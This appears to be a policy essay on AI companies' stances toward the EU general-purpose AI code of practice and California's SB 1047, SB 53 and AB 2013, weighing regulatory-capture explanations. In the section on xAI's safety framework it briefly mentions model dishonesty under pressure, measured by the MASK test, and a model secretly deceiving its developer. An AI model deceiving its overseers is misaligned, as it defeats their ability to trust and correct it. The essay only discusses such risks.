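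The Act provided for a fairly broad code. A European Parliament briefing, EPRS (2025), notes that under Article 56 the Code must cover "at least" the Act's duties for these models. Kaplan was right that some measures go further than the literal wording of Articles 53 and 55, but these are mostly organisational details and copyright safeguards and don't amount to a second law.

### Why the Code could cost an open-weight developer more

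A company can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. It can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, and it can't see what people do with copies on their own computers. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can study how customers use it, close an abusive account or quickly change a safeguard for everyone.

Some of the Code's measures are harder for an open-weight developer to carry out. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office told signatories at a July 2026 meeting that monitoring under Measure 3.5 can include analysis of how people actually use a model. A closed developer already has most of this information, while an open-weight developer would have to rely on public reports, outside research and whatever the companies hosting its model choose to share.

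Safeguards against infringing outputs are also harder to maintain when users can download the model. A filter that runs on the developer's servers doesn't cover downloaded copies, and users can retrain the model to remove safeguards built into it. The developer therefore has to do more before release, when it knows least about how people will use the model.

According to Digital Magazin, the AI Office also wants to accept clauses on marginal risk only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. These clauses let a developer judge a model by the danger it adds to what is already available. Supporters of open release often argue for judging models this way, since one more open model may add little to the risk from existing ones.

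The Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, as IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* explains. Llama 4, Meta's main open-weight family when the company refused to sign, exceeded the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk by an estimated factor of five.

The Code makes some allowances for open-source models. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* describes a provision exempting them from a commitment to forbid infringing uses in the terms of service. Communia reports that the final text kept the earlier improvements for open source. An open-weight developer also saves some money on security, because there is little point in guarding parameters that anyone can download.

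Refusing the Code gives Meta more room to propose its own method. It could argue, for instance, that thorough testing before release should make up for weaker monitoring afterwards. That would be a sensible reason for an open-weight developer to refuse, but attributing it to Meta is an inference, because Kaplan spoke only of "model developers" and "frontier AI models", terms that apply equally to closed developers.

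### The letter against SB 1047

Meta did make the open-weight argument in California a year earlier. In June 2024 Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer for policy, sent lawmakers a five-page letter about SB 1047. This was the first time Meta had spoken out about state-level AI regulation, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), a California politics newsletter. Sherman argued that the bill would make developers liable for scenarios they were not equipped to prevent, and that this risk would discourage them from keeping their technology open-source.

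The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes Sherman's objection to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". He also complained that the bill required companies to meet standards that did not exist, because there were no established benchmarks for its safety tests. He wrote that Meta shared Wiener's goal of safe development, but warned that the bill would close off an important route for startups to compete. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) quotes his prediction that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California".

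Wiener replied that the bill "doesn't cover startups" and "doesn't ban open sourcing". Both statements were essentially correct, but neither addressed Sherman's main point. A bill can discourage open release without banning it, and a startup that builds on Llama suffers if Meta stops publishing it, even if the bill doesn't cover the startup.

Other opponents made similar points. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched, called for duties only where developers have control. Its *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* argued that without this limit, liability for downstream uses would make open release "unviable". Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported critics' fear that companies like Meta would stop releasing open-weight models. The House Science Committee Democrats, who had no open-weight business to protect, agreed that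 the standards and benchmarks the bill relied on were badly underdeveloped.

Sherman was writing about the June text, but his main objection still partly applied after the later amendments, because the duty of reasonable care still covered many altered copies.

### SB 53 as "a positive step"

Meta was much friendlier to SB 53, at least once it had passed. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quoted a spokesperson saying that Meta "supports balanced AI regulation" and that the law was "a positive step in that direction". KQED counted Meta among the developers that "got behind" Wiener's effort, but this overstates Meta's support. Anthropic had endorsed the bill while the legislature could still have rejected it, whereas Meta gave up nothing by praising it after it passed. Meta was also funding political committees to influence AI policy.

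Meta's change in tone still makes sense, given that SB 53 dropped SB 1047's duty of care over altered copies and its ban on dangerous releases. Under SB 53, Meta could also write a safety framework that suits open releases. Wiener's office said in a California State Senate press release that the bill codified voluntary commitments on testing and safety protocols that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made.

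Meta softened its opposition when these duties disappeared, as would be expected of an open-weight developer. But SB 53 was also cheaper than SB 1047 for closed developers, so cost avoidance alone would predict the same change, which makes Meta's motive hard to identify.

The Code also differs from SB 53 in that it has a copyright chapter, calls for monitoring and risk reduction after release, and lets a regulator judge whether a company's measures are good enough. Copyright may well have mattered to Meta, because authors were already suing it in California over its use of pirated books for training. But Kaplan did not mention copyright, and Meta could have opted out of that chapter.

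Fines explain less of Meta's refusal than their size suggests, because they apply whether or not Meta signs the Code. The AI Act's 3 percent ceiling would be $4.9 billion on Meta's 2024 revenue of about $164.5 billion, far above SB 53's cap per violation. Engadget's *Meta says it won't sign the EU's AI code of practice* gives the maximum as 7 percent, but that ceiling is for prohibited uses of AI, not for breaches of the duties on general-purpose models.

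### From Llama to Muse

Meta's 2026 change in release strategy is a better test of the open-weight explanation. In April it launched Muse Spark, the successor to Llama 4, as a closed model. If open weights had been the main obstacle to signing the Code, Meta should then have become more willing to sign.

Meta has not announced any change of position. In October 2026, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the Code's signatories but not Meta, although it listed only examples. Mistral's signing counts somewhat against the open-weight explanation, since Mistral also releases open-weight models.

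It doesn't count heavily, because Meta never gave up open releases. In August 2026 it published Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, urged the United States to lower barriers for open models. In September, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta still planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 and had not decided about version 1.3, its most capable model so far. A company that wants to keep the option of open releases still has a reason to avoid commitments that would be hard to honour after one.

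Muse Glimmer didn't lead Meta to restate its case against the Code in terms of open weights either. At most, open weights probably contributed to the refusal. Meta's general dislike of the EU's rules explains the timing better, since the company kept the same position while its flagship model went from open to closed.

### What refusal has meant in practice

When Meta refused, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier warned that providers who did not sign "may be exposed to more regulatory scrutiny", Engadget reported. Meta also has no place in the Signatory Taskforce, where signatories and the AI Office discuss how to apply the Code, including at a July 2026 meeting on monitoring. Meta has therefore given up a say in how the office interprets the Code, even though the office may compare Meta's own measures with it and could use the comparison against the company.

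The Commission began using its enforcement powers in August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mätzler wrote that the office expected companies either to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If the office does proceed this way, Meta gains less freedom by refusing to sign than one would expect with a "voluntary" code.

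The EU made two sets of requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevented theft of their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that some providers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

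The other set, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, these companies had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

The Commission did not name the recipients of either set of requests. Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. All but Meta had signed the Code. Arab48 reported that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies. A request does not in itself mean that a company has broken the law.

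Meta may have avoided the copyright requests. *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, a blog post by Maynard based on summaries he collected himself, found that Meta had filed the Commission's standard form for Muse Spark, while Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had not filed it for any model. Maynard attributes most such gaps to the Act's transition period for older models, but that period doesn't cover models released in 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On this duty, Meta had done more than some companies that signed the Code.

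On 2 December 2026, the Commission publicly asked Meta, Google and Apple about apps that create fake nude images, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It made the request under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and the request was unrelated to Meta's refusal to sign the Code. The closer scrutiny that Regnier mentioned has not yet led the Commission to announce any penalty or formal finding against Meta under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

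### The separate code on labelling

In July 2026 Meta signed a different EU code of practice, which covers how companies mark and label AI-generated images, video, audio and text. Reinisch announced the decision in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*. This code is easy to confuse with the General-Purpose AI Code, which has a transparency chapter about documenting models that Meta has not signed.

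Over 180 organisations committed to the labelling code, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Reinisch, Meta's head of public policy in Europe, wrote that the code reflected work Meta had been doing since February 2024, when it set out its approach to labelling AI-generated content on its platforms. He also warned that a growing number of labels would overwhelm users and complicate regulation. Meta is evidently willing to sign a voluntary EU code that asks for something close to what the company already does.

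## xAI: signing only the safety chapter

xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the Code's safety and security chapter. Meta could also have signed part of the Code but refused all of it. On 31 July 2025, two days before the AI Act's duties for new models began, xAI announced on X that it supported AI safety and would sign the chapter. It called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an "over-reach", according to Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. xAI did not say which requirements it thought would harm innovation.

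The European Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code and mentions xAI separately. It says xAI must show that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties through "alternative adequate means".

xAI's choice is informative because it accepted the most demanding chapter, which applies only to systemic-risk models, and refused the two that apply to every provider. A company that simply wanted as few commitments as possible would have done the opposite, or signed nothing. Protective capture doesn't explain the choice either, because xAI's signature placed no duty on any other company.

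The explanation may be more practical. Article 55 of the Act gives little detail on how to reduce systemic risks, so the safety chapter shows a company much more clearly what regulators will accept. The Act requires only a policy on copyright, and xAI might have expected regulators to accept less than the Code demands.

### What xAI avoided by refusing two chapters

The transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting a model. It covers the model's design, computing power and energy use, the origin and amount of its training data, and how the company obtained that data. Companies that build on the model receive part of this information. The AI Office can request the information, and officials must protect any trade secrets in it.

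The copyright chapter could cost xAI more, mainly in data from websites that forbid crawling.

| Subject | What a signatory promises | What the AI Act requires anyway | What xAI might lose by signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | Complete the standard form and keep it current | Technical documentation for regulators and companies that build on the model | Freedom to choose the format and some of the detail |
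| Training data | Record its origin, its amount and how the company obtained it | Similar records, plus a public summary | Very little |
| Copyright opt-outs | Obey robots.txt and other recognised signals | A policy for respecting opt-outs | Data from sites that opt out, and room to dispute which signals count |
| Infringing outputs | Build safeguards and forbid infringing uses | No explicit duty | The cost of the safeguards and some freedom in product design |
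| Complaints | Give copyright owners a contact and a complaints procedure | No explicit duty | Staff time, and possibly a written record that helps people suing xAI |

Refusing the chapters did not excuse xAI from the Act's public summary of training data, which Maynard found it had not filed.

### The lawsuit against California's training-data law

xAI has fought a similar disclosure duty in California. Assembly Bill 2013, which Newsom signed in September 2024, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law lists 12 topics, including where the data came from, how much there is, whether the company bought or licensed it, and whether it contains copyrighted material. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, points out that the law has no size threshold. Like the two chapters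 xAI refused, it covers small developers as well as large ones.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. Its complaint called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

xAI made three constitutional arguments in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). First, it argued that forcing it to reveal trade secrets without compensation would be an unlawful taking of property. It claimed that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods for cleaning them, are trade secrets. In its example, most developers training models on legal documents might use the courts' own websites, while one gains an advantage from a less obvious source. If that developer had to name the source, its rivals could use it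 too.

xAI also argued that California was violating its right to free speech by compelling it to publish information that would help competitors more than consumers. Its third argument was that the law was too vague, since it doesn't define a "dataset" or explain how detailed a "high-level" summary must be.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. He accepted that xAI had standing to sue, partly because California would not rule out enforcing the law against it, as PPC Land reported. But he found the trade-secret claim too abstract because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry and had not shown what made its own data distinctive, according to the order quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

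On free speech, Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which states can regulate more easily than political speech. He did not decide whether the law was constitutional. He wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026), but it needed to show that it was likely to win.

xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. One of them, Danielle Forrest, also pressed California on the limits of its power to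 demand information. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, so developers still had to post the summaries.

### Copyright or secrecy

The lawsuit somewhat supports the idea that xAI wants to avoid copyright claims. An illustrator who suspects that Grok trained on her drawings could use a summary to see which sources to check. The Center for Investigative Reporting, a news publisher suing OpenAI and Microsoft over their use of its articles, filed a brief supporting the law. Mother Jones' *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI's Lawsuit* gives AI companies' use of newsrooms' work as one reason for the brief.

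xAI also tried to block the whole law, including the question of whether its data contains copyrighted material. The answer would tell a competitor very little but could interest a copyright owner. This is only modest evidence, though, because a company that considers a law unconstitutionally vague would normally challenge all of it.

The risk of copyright claims doesn't by itself explain why xAI went to court when OpenAI and Anthropic didn't. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, OpenAI was already facing copyright claims but posted a summary without suing, as did Anthropic. xAI had also published a limited disclosure as a precaution, which named broad groups of data much as OpenAI's did, but it told the court that California might still demand more.

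Secrecy explains xAI's opposition to California's AB 2013 better than it explains the company's refusal to sign the EU's transparency chapter, because the summary AB 2013 requires is public and the EU form mostly isn't. xAI's complaint about "over-reach" is fairly direct evidence that copyright mattered in its decision not to sign the EU copyright chapter. Meta never mentioned copyright when it refused to sign.

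xAI's next lawsuit had nothing to do with copyright. In April 2026 it challenged a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. The law would have required risk assessments and disclosures from companies that make or use AI for such decisions. xAI's claims included compelled speech, vagueness and improper interference with business outside Colorado, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The US Justice Department joined the case, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported.

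Three days later, the court approved an agreement between xAI and Colorado to pause enforcement. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* describes the order as blocking the law, but the court had not ruled on xAI's claims. Colorado then replaced the law with a narrower one, due to take effect in January 2027. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the lawsuit was still pending and enforcement was still suspended.

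Neither lawsuit challenges SB 53, although that law also makes xAI publish information about its models. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and mainly requires disclosures about catastrophic risks, so xAI has less to hide from competitors or copyright owners. A general dislike of compelled disclosure would have given xAI a reason to sue over SB 53 too.

### Musk's support for SB 1047

Elon Musk backed SB 1047, a stricter safety bill, a year before xAI signed the EU chapter. On 26 August 2024 he wrote on X that it was "a tough call" but that California "should probably pass" the bill, according to Fortune (2024). He added that he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years. The post was short and personal and proposed no amendments, so it doesn't show which of the bill's duties xAI would have welcomed.

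OpenAI had publicly opposed the bill only five days earlier. Musk co-founded OpenAI, later fell out with its leaders, and was suing the company when he wrote the post. He may have enjoyed taking the other side, but SB 1047 would have been a poor way to hurt OpenAI, because it was likely to put the same burdens on xAI. By 2025 the United States Studies Centre counted only three models above SB 53's thresholds, and named OpenAI and xAI as examples of their developers. SB 1047 had the same threshold for computing power.

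The bill might even have been harder on xAI than on OpenAI. Courts could have compared the two companies' safety protocols, and xAI, unlike OpenAI, had not yet published one when Musk wrote his post. Rivalry could explain the timing of his support, but not why he would accept such a comparison.

The case for sincere concern is stronger. Musk had warned about AI for years, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, ran the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors. But Musk's concern did not stop him from developing AI himself. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. xAI told the California court that it began developing its own models in March and April of that year. Musk may have believed he could build AI more safely than others, which would also have suited his business interests.

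xAI seems to have taken no public position on SB 53 before it passed. The California State Assembly analysis from September 2025 names Anthropic among the bill's supporters and several technology trade groups among its critics. If concern about catastrophe had driven Musk's support for SB 1047, he had reason to speak up for its lighter successor. His silence counts slightly against that explanation, though he may have thought the bill too weak to be worth the trouble.

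### What xAI's safety framework promises

xAI updated its safety framework on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued over AB 2013. In the document, xAI (2025) states that the framework complies with SB 53. It covers malicious use of AI and loss of control, and it sets one numerical limit for each.

For malicious use, xAI requires that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry before release. For loss of control, the limit is a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

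The MASK limit is very weak for a company that says it takes loss of control seriously. Both limits also measure how a model behaves, not how much damage it could do. A much more capable model would face the same limits, even though each of its dangerous answers might help an attacker far more. xAI lists several tests of dangerous capabilities, such as practical knowledge of virology, but sets no release limit for any of them. It says it plans to add more limits.

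The safeguards against biological and chemical weapons are more substantial. xAI worked with outside specialists to identify steps an attacker would need to complete, such as obtaining a pathogen or getting around export controls, and it uses filters to block detailed help with those steps. For cyberattacks, it relies on training models to refuse clearly criminal requests, because its models were less capable than human professionals in outside tests.

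SB 53 allows limits as weak as these, but the EU's safety chapter requires more. Signatories must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and assess harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The AI Office can challenge their reasoning. xAI's published limits alone would probably not meet this standard, so its decision to sign is some evidence that it was willing to do more. However, the Act's safety duties applied to xAI whether or not it signed.

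xAI also says that Grok's presence on X lets it watch the model in public and respond quickly to problems. In January 2026, California's Attorney General sent the company a cease-and-desist letter over alleged non-consensual imagery, according to AI CERTs. Such images fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but if the allegation is correct, xAI's public monitoring did not prevent a harm that was much easier to notice than a model secretly deceiving its developer.

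## Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and smaller developers

Four companies are too few to test how size affects a company's view of regulation. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have far more revenue than Anthropic or OpenAI and could absorb compliance costs more easily. If safety rules protect large firms, these three should have welcomed them, while startups and their investors should have objected most.

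### Google

Google opposed SB 1047 from early on. In June 2024 its head of AI and emerging tech policy, Alice Friend, wrote to Assembly members and the Newsom administration that the bill would undercut innovation without doing much about known risks, according to *Big Tech and the little guy*. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Google's claim that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment".

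Google still opposed SB 1047 after the August amendments. Some companies muted their criticism, but a Google spokesperson joined "many small and larger developers" in thanking Newsom for vetoing the bill, The Verge reported. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) also lists Google as an opponent, along with Meta and OpenAI.

Google's opposition to the bill is hard to explain as protective capture. Few companies could have paid for audits and safety protocols as easily. Its parent, Alphabet, had also invested in Anthropic (Nidumolu, *Anthropic says California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs*), so Google stood to gain a little even if the bill mainly helped Anthropic. A market leader with unusually high compliance costs might still oppose a protective rule, but nothing in Google's known objections suggests it had such costs. Cost avoidance explains its position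 better, though Google may also have thought the bill was bad policy.

Google signed the EU Code, with reservations. Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, announced the decision on 30 July 2025, twelve days after Meta refused. Kroet (2025) reported that Walker wrote that the final Code came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals, but that the Code and the AI Act could still slow the development and use of AI there. China Daily (2025) quotes his particular concerns about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets.

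Walker's objections were more specific than anything in Meta's statement, and his worry about copyright resembles xAI's. Yet Google signed all three chapters, including the one on copyright, so copyright concerns alone can't explain why xAI refused that chapter. Google's signature, like the other companies', is weak evidence of whether it wanted the rules to exist.

### Who opposed SB 53

Reports conflict on whether Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 53. Government Technology counted them among the bill's "largest and most vocal opponents". GigaLaw's *California Law Requires AI Companies to Disclose Safety Protocols* describes the signing as the end of a "lobbying battle" with companies like OpenAI and Meta. But the United States Studies Centre wrote that both had signalled "soft support".

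The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists the organisations that had registered a position on the bill. Anthropic is the only frontier developer among the supporters. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon appear on neither side. All nine opponents are trade or business groups, and four of them would have dropped their opposition if the legislature had made the changes they wanted. The California State Assembly analysis from July also names only trade or business groups as opponents.

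Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked Wiener why "the large platforms" were not taking a position, and he said he couldn't speak for them, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

A company can lobby without registering a position, so its absence from the list doesn't prove it was neutral. In early September, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that tech companies were "quietly pushing back". Critics complained about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws, mostly in Wiener's office rather than in public. Transformer describes OpenAI's August letter to Newsom in detail but doesn't attribute any of the private complaints to Google or Meta.

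| Date in 2025 | Company | Position on SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August | OpenAI | Asked Newsom to exempt companies that signed the Code or a federal safety agreement; did not name the bill |
| 8 September | Anthropic | Endorsed the bill |
| 11 September | Google, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon | Absent from the committee's lists of supporters and opponents |
| September, before the signing | Meta | Called the bill a step towards balanced regulation, with areas for improvement |
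| 29 September | Meta | Called the new law "a positive step" |
| After the signing | OpenAI | Welcomed a path towards harmonization with the federal government |

Meta's first favourable comment on SB 53 appeared in TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*. Meta spokesperson Jim Cullinan made it while Newsom could still have vetoed the bill, so Meta took slightly more of a risk than its statement on the day of the signing suggests.

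"Vocal opponents" is wrong about OpenAI and Meta on SB 53, although it would fairly describe their conduct on SB 1047. "Soft support" is reasonable for Meta from September, but for OpenAI only after the signing, because its August request would have removed most of the bill's effect on companies like itself. The claim of a lobbying battle may well be true of what happened in private.

Google's position is the least documented. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025) reports that Google, like Meta and OpenAI, had warned about state AI legislation. Google seems to have taken no public position on SB 53 itself. At most, one can say that it declined to support the bill and that the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that represents Google, opposed it.

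Opposition to SB 1047 the year before was much broader. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* counts 165 companies and organisations that registered against it. The nine opponents of SB 53 come from a single committee's list, so the two numbers may not be strictly comparable, but the drop is too large to dismiss. Large companies objected less when the duties were lighter, as one would expect if they mainly cared about their own costs.

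### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft seems to have said little in public about either California bill. KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* names it among the companies that lobbied in 2024 against a different bill, on discrimination by AI systems. KQED compares that campaign with the one against SB 1047 but doesn't make clear whether Microsoft took part in both.

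Microsoft was more open on the Code. China Daily reported that the company's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in July 2025 that it would likely sign. The European Commission lists Microsoft as a signatory of the whole Code.

Amazon also signed the whole Code. It seems to have taken no position in its own name on SB 1047, but the Chamber of Progress, which represents Amazon, Google and Meta, warned that the bill would "hamstring innovation", according to The Verge. Like Alphabet, Amazon had invested in Anthropic, but it didn't join Anthropic in endorsing SB 53.

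Both companies had a reason to dislike SB 1047 that Anthropic and OpenAI did not share. They rent out computing power, and the bill would have required them to identify large buyers. Neither registered a position on SB 53, which dropped that requirement. Their silence is weak evidence of what they wanted, but if they saw either bill as a way to hold back smaller rivals, they made no visible effort to help it pass.

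### Mistral and the smaller European signatories

Mistral, a French developer much smaller than its main American rivals, had joined calls to delay the AI Act. It still signed the Code, and was the first leading AI company to say it would.

The two positions are consistent. A company that wants to keep its costs down can reasonably ask for a delay to the Act's duties and, if it doesn't get one, sign the Code, because refusing to sign would not postpone those duties.

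Mistral's support for a delay fits the prediction that smaller developers resist rules with high fixed costs, but large European businesses also wanted a delay, which weakens this evidence. Mistral's support also counts against the idea that it hoped to use the Act against American competitors, since a delay would have applied to them too.

The European Commission lists 21 signatories of the full Code, many of them much smaller than Google or Microsoft. The smaller signatories include Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs in Germany, Pleias and LINAGORA in France, and Almawave and Domyn in Italy. The safety chapter covers only systemic-risk models, so only the transparency and copyright chapters, which xAI refused to sign, apply to many of the smaller signatories.

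These companies had fairly ordinary reasons to sign. The Act's basic duties covered them anyway, a ready-made form helps a small legal team, and a place on an official list may reassure customers. A developer that already trains on licensed data might also gain from the copyright chapter, because larger rivals would have more to change. A small firm would then benefit from its larger rivals' higher costs, which is the reverse of the usual regulatory capture argument.

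The list can't show how small developers in general felt about the Code, because it doesn't include those that found it too expensive or never looked at it.

### Andreessen Horowitz's case for startups

The fullest argument that SB 1047 would hurt small companies came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter to Wiener dated 2 August, the firm said it managed over $35 billion and had invested in nearly 100 AI companies. It was therefore defending its own portfolio as well as startups in general.

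Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill would handicap entrepreneurs and open-source projects "to the benefit of big tech", because large software companies have "armies of lawyers" while startups must pay for outside counsel. It also argued that audits and safety protocols might be simple for a large company but not for a startup. It added that startups could suddenly lose a model they depended on if the Attorney General made the developer shut it down.

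This argument about fixed costs is sound, but it matters only if the bill covered startups. Wiener had replied to critics that models costing less than $100 million to train were exempt. The firm countered that even early-stage startups routinely exceeded that figure, citing startups that had raised well over $100 million. Money raised is a poor measure of training cost because it also pays for salaries, failed experiments and multiple models, while the bill's test was the computing cost of training one model.

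The firm also predicted that many startups would soon meet the thresholds. It counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, up from none 16 months earlier, and expected the number of covered models to at least triple within a year. But the bill applied that threshold to further training of someone else's covered model and set a higher one for new models. The three examples were Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's GPT-4, none of which came from the kind of small company the firm wrote the letter to protect.

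Its complaint about fine-tuning was stronger. The version of the bill it criticised set no minimum cost for companies that adapted a covered model, so the bill could have come to cover small firms as computing prices fell. The final text added a $10 million minimum.

In its letter, Andreessen Horowitz wrote that the bill would benefit big tech, but also that "nearly every major developer and investor" had concerns about it. Both claims could be true despite the apparent contradiction, because a rule can hurt startups more than large companies and still leave the large companies worse off, as in the two-firm model. In that case, the large companies would have no reason to lobby for the rule, and its harmful side effect on startups would not be evidence of capture.

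More than 130 startup founders also objected, signing a letter with the incubator Y Combinator that criticised the bill's "vague language", The Markup reported. Wiener complained in *Big Tech and the little guy* that critics from Y Combinator had falsely claimed developers would go to prison if a model they released caused harm.

SB 53 removed much of the basis for these objections, since companies with revenue of $500 million or less face only light duties and no civil penalties. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, acknowledged that it had "thoughtful provisions" for startups but still warned that regulating how companies develop AI risked "entrenching the biggest players", as Lima-Strong reported. His objection went beyond what happens to startups that grow past the revenue threshold. Because the firm raised the same alarm about SB 1047's $100 million training-cost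 test and SB 53's $500 million revenue test, it probably objects to regulating development at all, so its warnings are a poor guide to how much either bill would burden startups.

### Imbue and other small supporters

At least one small developer, the AI startup Imbue, disagreed with the investors. It wrote a letter supporting SB 1047 as "one of the few companies that may in the future develop models" covered by the bill. *Support for SB 1047*, a campaign page, quotes Imbue as saying that the bill struck an appropriate balance and that frontier developers could adopt strong safety practices and remain competitive.

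Imbue is a useful case because it expected to bear the costs of SB 1047 eventually. If the bill had been an obvious barrier to entry, a company hoping to enter the market should have been among the first to complain. But the costs were still distant, and supporting the bill may have helped Imbue's reputation. Imbue is also only one company, and the people quoting it were campaigning for the bill.

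The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis lists several other small technology companies, including Elicit and Scorecard, among SB 53's registered supporters. They were probably far below the computing threshold, so supporting the bill placed almost no burden on them.

### Where size predicts a company's position

The startup founders who fought SB 1047 best fit the idea that large firms favour safety rules and small firms resist them. Andreessen Horowitz fits too, as an investor in small firms, though it kept objecting after California had exempted most of those firms. Mistral's support for a delay fits loosely.

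Google's opposition to SB 1047 is the clearest evidence against the regulatory capture explanation. Support for the bill from Imbue, a smaller developer, is weaker evidence against it. Microsoft and Amazon don't fit the explanation either, since they endorsed neither California bill. The EU Code is a poor test because companies of every size signed it.

Most of the support for the regulatory capture explanation therefore comes from small firms' fears. Those fears may have been sincere, and they were justified in a few details, but they are evidence only of what startups expected to lose. To show that large companies sought those losses, one would need evidence that they asked for the rules, and Anthropic was the only frontier developer that publicly endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

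## Whether the rules burden rivals or were weakened for everyone

Protective capture requires a rule that costs rivals more than it costs the companies supporting it (more than twice as much per unit, in the two-firm model). SB 53 is poorly suited to burdening small entrants because it requires very little of them. The AI Act would suit that purpose better, since a startup with a large enough model has the same safety duties as Google. The case that capture weakened the rules is stronger, at least for SB 53, which the legislature cut back sharply a week before passing it.

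### Who was above each threshold

According to The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), only OpenAI and the startup Inflection had a model above 10^25 operations in December 2023, when EU negotiators were settling the AI Act, and Inflection's figure was still unconfirmed. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Baidu had models above 10^24 operations but none above 10^25. If Inflection's figure was right, a threshold of 10^25 would have covered a startup before it covered Google.

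In July 2025, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote that they had assumed "only about 5-15 providers" would have systemic-risk duties. Their statement, which opens Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples.

| Threshold | Date | Above it | Below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 10^25 operations | December 2023 | OpenAI, possibly Inflection | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Baidu |
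| SB 1047, 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | June 2024 | No publicly known model | Every developer |
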